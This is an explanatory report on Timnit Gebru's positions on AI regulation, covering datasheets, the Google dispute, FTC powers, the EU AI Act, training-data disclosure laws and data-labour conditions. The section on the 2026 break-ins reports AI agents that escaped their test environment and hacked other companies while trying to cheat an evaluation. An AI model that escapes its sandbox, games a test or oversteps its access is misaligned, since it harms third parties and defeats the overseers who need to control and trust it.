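# Timnit Gebru's positions on AI regulation and governance

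## Who is Timnit Gebru, and what does she ask governments to do?

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) can harm people, and one of the best-known critics of the companies that build it. She co-led a research team on AI ethics at Google until December 2020, when she left in a public dispute over a paper. A year later she founded the independent Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Since then she has argued in op-eds, policy briefs, talks and interviews about what governments should require of the AI industry. Her starting point is that regulators should treat AI companies like any other companies.

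### From circuits to datasets

Gebru grew up in Addis Ababa in an Eritrean family. At 15 she fled the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, and she came to the United States as a refugee by way of Ireland. She studied electrical engineering at Stanford and built audio circuits for Apple before beginning a PhD in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images (Simonite, 2021, *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*). For her doctorate, she and her collaborators built software that identified 22 million cars in Google Street View photos of 200 US cities. She then compared the cars with census and crime records. Areas with more pickup trucks tended to have more white residents, and those with more vans tended to have more crime.

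The project made her well known in Silicon Valley, but it later bothered her. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program US courts used to predict who would reoffend, made more false predictions of reoffending for Black people than for white people. The program's maker disputed the analysis. Gebru began to wonder whether the crime records in her own study reflected biased policing. She wrote in the last chapter of her thesis that most work of this kind, including hers, had a bias problem.

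In February 2018, Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, who had started the work as a student at MIT, published results from Gender Shades, a project that tested commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photo. Services from companies including IBM and Microsoft, Gebru's employer at the time, were nearly perfect on white men but highly inaccurate on Black women. The cause seemed to be that engineers had trained the software on photos scraped from the web, where men and white people appear more often than others.

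Her next idea came from her years at Apple. Electrical engineers read a standard sheet listing a component's properties before they put it into a phone. AI engineers had no such habit with data. They generally took whatever was easiest to get and assumed that more was better. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru and her co-authors proposed that whoever assembles a dataset should write down how they collected it, from whom, and what it is fit for, so that other engineers can judge whether to build on it. When an interviewer from The Markup later asked what oversight of AI models she wanted, she began her answer with this paper and circuit design.

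Google hired Gebru in September 2018 to lead its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, who had started it. In January 2019 she, Mitchell and seven colleagues extended the datasheet idea to finished models with "model cards", which describe the conditions under which a model is likely to be accurate and where it is likely to fail. Google's cloud division published model cards for some products, including face detection. So a company will sometimes document its systems when no law requires it, but it then decides which systems to document and how much to disclose.

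### The Stochastic Parrots paper

The paper that led to her departure from Google was about large language models, the software behind today's chatbots. Engineers make such a model by running a program over an enormous body of text, the training data, and the program repeatedly adjusts itself until it captures statistical patterns such as which words tend to follow which. The finished model can then produce a likely continuation of a passage. Most of the training data comes from the web, because no other source is big enough. Google's BERT, from the late 2010s, used 3.3 billion words, and OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, used almost half a trillion.

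In September 2020 Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of this technology without inviting anyone from their team. That month Gebru wrote to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and they agreed to write something with Mitchell and others. Their paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, was published in 2021. It surveyed earlier research, with 128 citations by Gebru's count, and contained no new experiments. One academic who read it before publication called it "middle of the road".

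*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* named several harms. Training a large model takes a great deal of electricity and money. The training data is so vast that nobody can clean it or even know what is in it, which is the problem *Datasheets for Datasets* was meant to prevent. Text from the web also carries the prejudices of the people who write most of it, and a model trained on that text can repeat them. Gebru still makes this point. In an August 2026 interview, Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), she said the internet "represents hegemonic views". The paper also warned that a model can produce fluent language without understanding any of it, which makes it useful for disinformation. The title refers to this lack of understanding: "stochastic" means governed by chance, and a parrot repeats bad language without knowing what it implies.

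The part Gebru has carried into policy is the complaint about undocumented data, which does not depend on whether the parrot comparison fits the far more capable systems of 2026.

### The break with Google

According to Simonite, Google vice president Megan Kacholia told Gebru in November 2020 to retract the paper or remove her name and those of several team members from it. The paper had already passed Google's internal review and been submitted to a conference. Gebru's manager had a document listing the paper's supposed flaws, but he had instructions to read it to her rather than send it. She spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply.

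On December 1 she sent two emails. In the first, she offered Kacholia to remove her name from the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open review process for future work. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to make sure her team could cope. In the second, sent to an internal list for women at Google Brain, the company's main AI lab, she accused Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and dismissed its diversity programs as a waste of time. The next day Kacholia turned down the offer and wrote that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects", and that parts of the second email were inconsistent with how a Google manager should behave.

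Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned and it accepted her resignation. Both accounts rest on the same emails. She had made a conditional offer to leave at a later date, and Google refused the condition and chose the date itself. A year later, the presenter of PBS's *Fmr. Google Insider on Whistleblowers, Unions and AI Bias* (2021) still gave both versions when introducing her.

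The two sides also disagree about the reason. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of research, said that the paper fell below the company's standard, in part because it left out newer work on making language models use less energy, and that Gebru and her coauthors had not followed the approval process. Gebru blamed racism, sexism and censorship. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, which weakens Dean's first point. But some colleagues had found Gebru hard to work with, and one told Simonite that her behavior was "very far outside the norm". Simonite could not establish who at Google decided to suppress the paper, or why.

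By mid-December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a petition against her dismissal, and nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Google's chief executive. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell too, saying she had taken confidential documents. Mitchell had earlier tried to save the paper by telling executives that publishing it would help show Google could police itself.

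Gebru set out much of her later program in an interview with MIT Technology Review (2020), twelve days after her exit from Google. She said she could not understand how anyone still expected technology companies to regulate themselves. Ethics researchers could do honest work inside a company, she thought, only with labor protection, whistleblower protection and outside oversight. Without those, they were doing what Mitchell called "fig leaf" work. She also wanted governments to give the public a say before officials adopt AI tools, citing New Orleans, where the police, without a vote or any public discussion, had used software from the data company Palantir to predict crime.

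### DAIR, a memoir and a prize

Gebru launched DAIR on December 2, 2021, a year to the day after leaving Google, to give researchers an alternative to funding from technology companies and the military. DAIR builds technology as well as criticizing it. One of its first projects used AI and satellite images to study South African townships and the legacy of apartheid. In a July 2026 interview, Scientific American's *Timnit Gebru*, she was still critical of AI research, calling it "corporate-driven and sloppy". She complained that people in the field skip basic practices such as proper documentation, and said the first thing to change was where the money comes from.

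Gebru's memoir, *Deep Unlearning*, is due from Simon & Schuster on February 16, 2027, though she spent much of 2026 giving interviews about it. The book is part autobiography and part manifesto. According to the blurb for Verso's edition, it will describe what AI could be and who should own it, with small systems rooted in communities in place of a few giant ones.

On September 30, 2026, she received one of that year's four Right Livelihood Awards. A Swedish-German philanthropist created the prize in 1980 to honor work toward a more just and peaceful world, according to ABC News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026), and the foundation chose from 200 nominations. The citation in Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) commends her for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence", which is a fair description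 of her aims but not evidence for or against the effectiveness of her policies.

### The premise and the four demands

All of Gebru's proposals rest on the premise that the people and companies deploying AI are responsible for its harms. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Four of the people behind the Stochastic Parrots paper replied on March 31. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* lists them as Gebru, Mitchell, Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major. They wrote in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems".

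On this view, responsibility for an AI system's errors lies with the people and companies behind it, never the system itself. For the services tested in Gender Shades, engineers chose the photos, managers judged the product ready, and a company put it on sale. If the software misidentifies a woman, her complaint is against those people and that company.

The premise settles who must answer for a harm. It leaves open how capable or dangerous AI may become, and someone who fears that AI will wipe out humanity could accept it, since companies build the systems in that scenario too. What Gebru takes from it is a set of four demands on governments:

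- Enforce existing law, meaning law that applies to AI companies without mentioning AI, such as consumer protection, labor, antitrust, civil rights and product liability law.
- Compel companies to disclose what data they trained their systems on and how they treated the people who prepared it.
- Protect workers, including employees who speak up and the data workers, often contractors, who label, filter and moderate the material that goes into AI.
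- Keep AI companies, and the funders of the effective altruism movement, from writing the rules.

The demands support one another. To trace a harm back to somebody's decision, a regulator needs to know what went into the product, and often the only people who can say are workers who risk their jobs by talking. In the autumn of 2026, Gebru pressed the fourth demand hardest. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports that President Trump and the heads of leading AI firms signed voluntary safety standards at the White House on September 29. Two days later, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru said that AI executives were lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid being "liable through existing laws". She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes, to its own advantage, the rules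 meant to restrain it.

Gebru uses the terms effective altruism (EA) and longtermism. EA is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good, and it is a major funder of work on extreme risks from AI. Longtermism, which many people in EA support, is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru says she asked Elon Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the existential risk. As she remembers it, Musk replied that climate change would not kill every human and AI could.

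Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They say these overlapping ideologies drive the pursuit of human-level AI.

### Where she has said it

Gebru has set out these views across several texts. The best evidence of what she thinks is what she has published under her name alone, such as a December 2021 op-ed in the Guardian. Other texts have several authors or signatories, including the reply to the pause letter, a 2023 policy brief on the European Union's AI Act, and an essay on AI's "millions of underpaid workers" whose authors also include Adrienne Williams. KQED's *The Fight for “Ethical AI” and the Hidden Laborers Behind Artificial Intelligence* discusses that essay. A joint text shows only what she was willing to sign, not which sentences are hers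 or which proposals she would give up first.

Her interviews are another source, and she is often bluntest in them. They record her spoken words, though not always exactly. MIT Technology Review condensed its conversation with her, and Duran warns that his transcripts may contain errors.

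## Does she think existing law is enough?

Gebru does not think existing law is enough, though her latest remarks can sound as if she does. In October 2026 she charged that AI executives want their own rules so they can escape existing law. Her charge depends on how the companies describe their products. Democracy Now! quotes her as saying that they market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". Courts and regulators have long experience with faulty products, and if a chatbot is one, an injured customer can sue its maker under existing law. But a chatbot presented as a new kind of mind seems to need new laws, which the companies can offer to help write.

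The law professor Zephyr Teachout had made much the same case a few days earlier, in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). Teachout listed the companies' requests, including immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator that deals only with AI, and a federal override of state laws. The list is decent evidence that the industry wants separate treatment, but weaker evidence of the motive, because some of the industry's critics want a specialist regulator too. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) complain that the US never regulated the older markets run by Big Tech, and call for a new expert agency. A better test of any proposed AI law is whether it would add to companies' existing duties or replace them.

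Gebru has said little about the agencies that would enforce existing law. In the phrases quoted from the October interview, she names neither an agency nor a statute. In a 2023 Guardian interview, quoted in Fortune (2023), she repeated her doubts about self-regulation and added, "We need regulation". Sarah Myers West, who worked with Gebru on the 2023 EU brief and helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group, has been more specific. On the institute's website, she calls starting with existing laws "the more straightforward path" and says that the FTC can in effect create new rules for AI companies. Gebru may not agree with her on every detail, but the FTC is the obvious agency on which to test Gebru's claim, since it polices misleading and harmful conduct across most of the US economy.

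### What the FTC can do

The FTC's main power comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices, whatever technology is involved. A practice is deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their decision. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

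If a company sells face-analysis software as biased as the services in Gender Shades and advertises it as accurate for everyone, the advertising is deceptive. If the company makes no such claim, the FTC can still argue that the sale is unfair, but it needs evidence of injury. In 2023 the FTC brought an unfairness case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology.

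Regulators had warned companies that existing law could apply to their algorithms. The law professor Calo (2021) describes an April 2021 blog post in which an FTC staff attorney warned that the agency could act against "racially biased algorithms" and against companies that exaggerate how fair their hiring software is. According to ML Strategies' *FTC and AI*, officials from the FTC, the Justice Department and the agencies for consumer finance and equal employment said in a joint statement in April 2023 that their existing powers "apply to the use of automated systems", although the statement itself was not enforceable.

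The FTC's most drastic remedy is to make a company delete a model. It did this in 2021 to Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever and had used customers' photos to develop face-recognition technology. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about whether face recognition was on by default and had broken a promise to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts. The settlement required it to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. Such an order would hurt a company that has spent a fortune training a large language model far more than most fines would, but the FTC would first have to find out what data went into the model.

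Everalbum paid no fine, which illustrates the biggest limit on the FTC's power. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can seek fines if the company breaks a more specific rule that carries penalties or later violates an order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also took away the agency's main way of winning refunds for consumers in federal court. So for a first offense, a company can lose its model and be placed under an order that often lasts 20 years, without directly paying any money.

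How far Section 5 reaches also depends on who runs the FTC. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, describes the agency's 2024 settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that the agency had to prove substantial injury and could not punish a developer because other people might misuse a general tool. Ferguson later became chair, and by the end of 2025 the FTC had canceled the settlement order.

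Regulators could also overreach, because a power broad enough to cover biased software could be used in ways that Gebru would presumably oppose. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, attack a proposed FTC policy on "the suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. They say the policy would make the government an arbiter of truth.

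### What the 2023 brief asks for

Gebru has also backed new law, most clearly in Europe. In April 2023 she was the first of about 60 people to sign *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023), a policy brief that aimed to close a gap in the EU's draft AI Act. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal put documentation and other duties on "high-risk" AI, and defined high risk by what a system was for. General-purpose AI, the EU's term for models that people can adapt to many uses, has no specific purpose, so its developers had almost no duties under the draft. The duties fell on whoever later adapted the model to, say, screen job applicants.

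The signatories asked first for a broad scope, so that the law would not focus on chatbots just because ChatGPT was in the news. Their definition covers any model that can be adapted to different high-risk uses, including ordinary statistical models that are used to predict health risks from hospital records or decide who gets welfare benefits.

The signatories' central claim is that some risks are inherent in the model. A model may produce hate speech, or reproduce phone numbers and medical documents it has memorized, whether the customer is building a poetry app or a credit checker. They say that developers can address such harms only in the model itself. That is a little too strong, since the customer can at least filter the model's output. But usually only the developer can inspect the training data or retrain the model.

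The signatories therefore wanted the law to give developers duties at every stage, from collecting, cleaning and labeling the data to testing the finished model. Otherwise, they argued, a developer could profit from a product built on its model while the smaller company that made the product took the blame.

For the same reason, the signatories rejected letting developers avoid their duties with a disclaimer. A later draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, would have allowed this if a developer's instructions ruled out all high-risk uses, unless the developer had sufficient reason to expect misuse. The signatories compared such disclaimers to companies' privacy notices, which rarely tell users how their data is being used.

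Finally, the signatories warned that a law naming a few tests would let developers pass those and stop, because no settled method existed for testing the full range of harms. A face-recognition system, for example, can score well overall and still do much worse on racial minorities. The signatories wanted civil society groups and independent researchers to help set the standards. They also wanted standard documentation, Gebru's best-known idea, building on datasheets and model cards, because without it regulators would be "left in the dark". But they called documentation "only one step" in a broader evaluation.

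The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts duties directly on developers of general-purpose models, including a duty to publish a summary of their training data.

All of this is consistent with what Gebru said in October 2026. She objected to special rules that replace liability, while the rules proposed in the brief would add to it. The point about disclaimers is the same complaint, since a developer can use a disclaimer to shift its liability to someone else. Existing law could not achieve what the brief proposes, because the FTC can act against a company for publishing a false datasheet, but Section 5 does not require the company to write one.

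It remains unclear how much new law she wants in the United States. The brief was a joint text about a European bill. It probably reflects some compromise, because its signatories also included researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which work on the extreme risks she usually plays down.

### The 2026 break-ins

Events in the summer of 2026 tested both kinds of law. In July, OpenAI was evaluating AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, with some of their safeguards turned down. The agents escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at least one other company. According to Slabe's *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026), they were trying to cheat on the evaluation. An outside investigation found that about 700 agents had taken part. Anthropic then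 checked its own tests and found three intrusions it had missed, and Meta made a similar disclosure.

US authorities responded with the laws they had. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that a coalition of state attorneys general had demanded answers from the company in August. Ferguson, who had been so cautious over Rytr, now said that consumer protection and product liability law should come first, with new laws only if those failed. At a Reuters event on September 25, Zweifel-Keegan reports, he dismissed the idea that an AI agent's independence frees its owner from responsibility: "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also warned against listening only to the big AI companies on regulation. Ferguson is a Republican who chairs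 the FTC under President Trump, and on these two points he sounds a lot like Gebru.

*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, from CBS News, confirms that the FTC opened an investigation over the summer. On October 14 the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The marketing materials matter because, to prove deception, the FTC would need a promise to compare with the company's conduct. Unfairness looks harder to prove, since the FTC would have to show substantial injury to consumers and the known victims were other companies. Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding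 Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. People at other AI companies received demands too.

California went further and sued OpenAI on November 16. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and its way of developing models a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers the community at large. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. He is also seeking civil penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem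 every major lab has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

The Florida Attorney General had already sued OpenAI over harms to ChatGPT users under the state's general consumer law, which bans deceptive and unfair trade practices, and sought to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable.

The European Commission gained new powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models itself and restrict their sale, as The Next Web reported that month. By October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. But some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. The exemption does not extend to testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a trial outside the laboratory to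 gather data. That definition fits a planned experiment better than an escape and a break-in at a real company. If the lawyers are right, the Act does not cover the early stage of development that Gebru and her co-signatories most wanted to cover.

| | FTC | California | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information it can demand | Documents and testimony | Documents and testimony, through subpoenas and then the court | Documents, and access to evaluate the model itself |
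| Changes it can seek | An order on the company's conduct, possibly including deletion of a model | A court order to change business practices | Corrective measures, or limits on sale in the EU |
| Money | Generally no fine for a first violation | Civil penalties and surrender of profits | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Main obstacle | Proving deception or substantial injury to consumers | Proving nuisance or unfair conduct in court | The research exemption |
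| Latest reported step | Demands for testimony, October 26 | Suit filed November 16 | Formal investigations planned for as early as December, according to Bloomberg |

The American response supports half of Gebru's position. California sued OpenAI within four months of the attack, without waiting for Congress. But existing law worked slowly. California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and then refused to give details. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted documents. The Trump administration seems to have noticed this problem too. Curi reports that in October, a federal task force that Ferguson co-chairs announced an industry-wide mandate to report incidents immediately.

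Criminal law has a different gap. The main federal hacking statute applies to a person who "intentionally" gets into a computer. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm testified in the Senate that such laws fit autonomous agents badly. If no human at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face, it is hard to say who committed the crime. Slabe proposes a new corporate offense for preventable harm.

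### Khan's argument and Marcus's reply

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, makes the best-known case that existing law is enough. *A Reminder From Lina Khan* (Wright, 2026) reports a post on X in which she wrote that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives over "dangerous, unvetted, or defective products". She added that debates about new legal regimes should not distract from this.

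Khan's more original suggestion uses another part of Section 5, which bans "unfair methods of competition". In 1934 the Supreme Court considered the case of R. F. Keppel & Bro., a candy company that sold sweets to children with a gamble attached. Rivals who thought this was wrong lost business unless they copied it. The court held that the FTC could stop the practice even though it was not a crime. Khan argues that the same reasoning covers an AI company that does something dangerous while knowing that its rivals may feel forced to follow. This is clever because AI companies tend to use the race between them as an excuse, and Khan's argument makes it the offense. But a judge would have to extend a ruling about penny candy a long way to apply it to the testing of frontier AI models.

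Four days later, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, published *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026), a rebuttal to a similar view from the investors David Sacks and Joe Lonsdale. Marcus agrees that companies should pay for the damage they cause, but he objects to using liability as an argument against regulation. He points out that commercial aviation has both, and would not be safe without rules on matters such as aircraft design. He also quotes Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, who notes that cars, drugs and financial services have government standards, verification and incident reporting as well as liability.

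Marcus had argued this in the Senate in May 2023, when Senator Josh Hawley asked why Congress shouldn't just let people sue. Hawley worried that the industry would capture any new agency. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade or more, and that nobody knew how some older laws, such as copyright, applied to AI. Ramzanali and Lenhart add that the problem grows with time. They compare old laws stretched to cover new technology to hasty software patches, each of which makes the next one harder.

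Gebru has asked for both, so Marcus's argument is not an objection to her position, only a reason not to read her October remarks as a complete policy. Khan can mostly use her powers only after something has gone wrong, and the regulator then has to reconstruct what happened from whatever the company kept and is willing to hand over. The documentation described in the 2023 brief would already exist before any harm occurred, which would make the lawsuits Gebru wants quicker to bring and easier to win.

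## What should companies disclose, and how should workers be protected?

Gebru's model for disclosure is the datasheet. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) listed many questions about a dataset's life, from why it was created to who will maintain it. Most concern the data itself, such as where it came from, whether it identifies people and whether those people consented. But one is about who collected the data and how much they were paid, so Gebru treated workers' pay as part of a dataset's documentation from the start.

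### What a datasheet records

For example, Gebru and her co-authors filled in a datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photos released in 2007 for face recognition research. It holds 13,233 images of 5,749 people, all from online news. About 77.5% of them are male and 83.5% are White. Nobody asked for their consent, since the photos were already public. The datasheet lists high-stakes tasks such as law enforcement as unsuitable uses. A company that sells face recognition to the police could learn from the datasheet that a high score on this dataset is poor evidence of how its product will perform on Black women.

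The datasheet leaves some questions unanswered. It lists "Unknown" for whether anyone reviewed the project's ethics. It mentions that crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk later labeled each person's age, gender and race, but omits their pay. Gebru and her co-authors were documenting someone else's dataset years after it was made, and they chose it largely because its creators had kept unusually good records. Because unrecorded facts can't be recovered later, the paper tells creators to read the questions before they collect any data.

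"Datasheets for Datasets" was written for people who build and use datasets, and it did not ask for a law. It mentions policymakers only as others who might benefit. On a lawyer's advice, Gebru and her colleagues cut the questions directly about regulatory compliance. Microsoft, Google and IBM tried out datasheets internally, but Gebru and her colleagues conceded that companies would probably write them only if doing so fitted their existing routines, which could mean recording less. They also warned that a datasheet does not prove what is in a dataset.

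By March 2023 Gebru wanted the law to require companies to document and disclose their training data and the design of their models, a demand she and her co-authors made in their reply to the pause letter. Her exit from Google had already given her a reason to distrust voluntary disclosure. Two weeks before the reply, OpenAI gave her another when it released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out how it had put together the training data, citing competition and safety.

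### What the law now requires

The EU and California have both since made developers publish something about their training data, but neither requires a datasheet.

The EU's summary follows a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. A developer has to name the main public datasets it used, list the web domains it took the most material from, and say whether it used customers' data or text generated by other models. The developer gives the amount of text as one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The Commission could not fine anyone for a bad summary until August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

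California's law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics developers must address, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it. The law covers both free and paid products and has no exemption for small companies. It sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

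None of the 12 topics covers the people who labeled the data, and the EU template doesn't require developers to disclose those workers' pay. A developer can therefore comply with both laws and leave out the part of the datasheet that Gebru's later work is about.

CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies working to comply with the California law. But OpenAI's disclosure covers all its systems together and sorts the data into broad groups, such as public material, data from partners, and information from users and "human trainers". The disclosure from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is similarly broad. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's chatbot, Grok, was trained on one of her drawings. She might find a source and a range of dates to check, but the law does not expressly require a searchable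 list of works.

xAI sued California in December 2025 over its training data disclosure law. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's court complaint, which calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and describes datasets as valuable "precisely because they are not public". The company argues that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial list of sources. It also says the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and takes its property without compensation.

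California replies that the summaries are ordinary product information. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports the state's argument that they help consumers choose between models, which makes them "classic commercial speech" that a government can regulate more freely. A group of AI researchers backed the state. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) quotes their warning that undisclosed data can hide personal information, illegal material and "benchmark contamination", where a model has already seen the test questions used to grade it.

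In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's case against it continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he faulted xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals". An appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28. One of its judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. According to legal experts in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a broad ruling for xAI could also bring down other states' disclosure laws.

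The trade-secret objection is weak against AB 2013, because the published summaries reveal so little and California says xAI has not named a specific secret it would have to publish. It would be much stronger against a full datasheet, since Gebru and her co-authors admitted in 2018 that datasheets might expose proprietary information. One answer is to give the public a summary and the regulator the rest. The EU's AI Act already does this by requiring developers to keep a more detailed technical file, including how they obtained and selected their data, and to give it to the Commission in confidence on request. That would meet most of the objection, but it would deny independent researchers the full details, and Gebru's best-known findings came from research that no regulator had ordered.

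### The people who label the data

In *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Adrienne Williams, Milagros Miceli and Timnit Gebru argue that ending the exploitation of workers should be central to AI ethics. Williams used to deliver packages for Amazon, and Miceli is a researcher who has worked with data workers in Syria, Bulgaria and Argentina. They begin their history of modern AI in 2009, when researchers released ImageNet, a huge set of labeled photos. Labeling a million images had seemed hopeless until Mechanical Turk let researchers split the job among thousands of strangers for a few cents a task. In 2012 a program trained on ImageNet beat its rivals by a wide margin at recognizing objects, and the industry's demand for labeled data has been strong ever since.

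The essay reports pay as low as $1.46 an hour after tax. Companies recruit refugees, prisoners and other people with few options, usually through contractors, and monitor them with software. In Kenya, moderators who reviewed Facebook posts for the contractor Sama had 50 seconds to decide whether a video was too violent, regardless of its length. Moderation counts as data work because companies use the moderators' decisions to train automatic filters.

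Gebru and her co-authors also make a bolder claim, that companies unable to exploit labor would spread harmful technology more slowly because it would no longer be profitable. The case for decent pay does not depend on this claim, which is doubtful for the largest developers. They spend so much on chips and electricity that they could probably triple a labeler's wages without changing their plans.

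Williams and colleagues mainly want workers to organize across borders, with well-paid engineers standing up for badly paid contractors. They point to two Amazon designers, Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, who helped lead a climate campaign that 8,700 employees signed on to. Amazon threatened them over the campaign but fired them only after their group invited colleagues to hear from warehouse workers. The US labor board found the firings illegal, and Amazon settled.

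The essay ends by calling for "stronger labor protections and real consequences" but does not draft a law. The rule that follows most directly would make an AI company responsible for pay and conditions at its contractors, because otherwise the company could respond to a scandal by switching contractors.

That is roughly what happened at Sama, according to *Content moderation* (Gebrekidan, 2024). Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan moderated Facebook posts there from 2021 and later questioned more than 15 people, mostly former colleagues. Basic pay was about $1.50 an hour, or 40,000 Kenyan shillings a month after tax. Moderators who stayed above 90% accuracy got a $100 bonus every three months. After TIME magazine exposed these conditions in 2022, Sama raised monthly pay to 60,000 shillings, but moderators say it also cut their "wellness breaks". In January 2023 Meta ended the contract and 260 moderators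 lost their jobs. They sued, saying the companies were punishing them for trying to form a union, and that Meta's next contractor would not hire anyone who had worked at Sama.

Sama has called such allegations "disappointing and inaccurate", and Meta says it requires its contractors to offer industry-leading pay, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025). In 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that the moderators could sue Meta itself in Kenya. The ruling is a step toward the rule the essay implies.

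### The Data Workers' Inquiry

Gebrekidan wrote her report for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project that DAIR runs with two German research institutions. *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (2025), which Gebru co-wrote with Miceli, Dinika and others, explains how the project works. It is named after a questionnaire that Karl Marx wrote for French workers in 1880. Between 2023 and 2025, the organizers hired 25 data workers in ten countries as researchers, for 50 to 70 hours each at €35 an hour, about what a junior researcher earns in Germany. Each worker chose a question, interviewed colleagues and decided how to present the findings. Lawyers checked the work before publication. The 21 finished works include reports, comics, podcasts and films.

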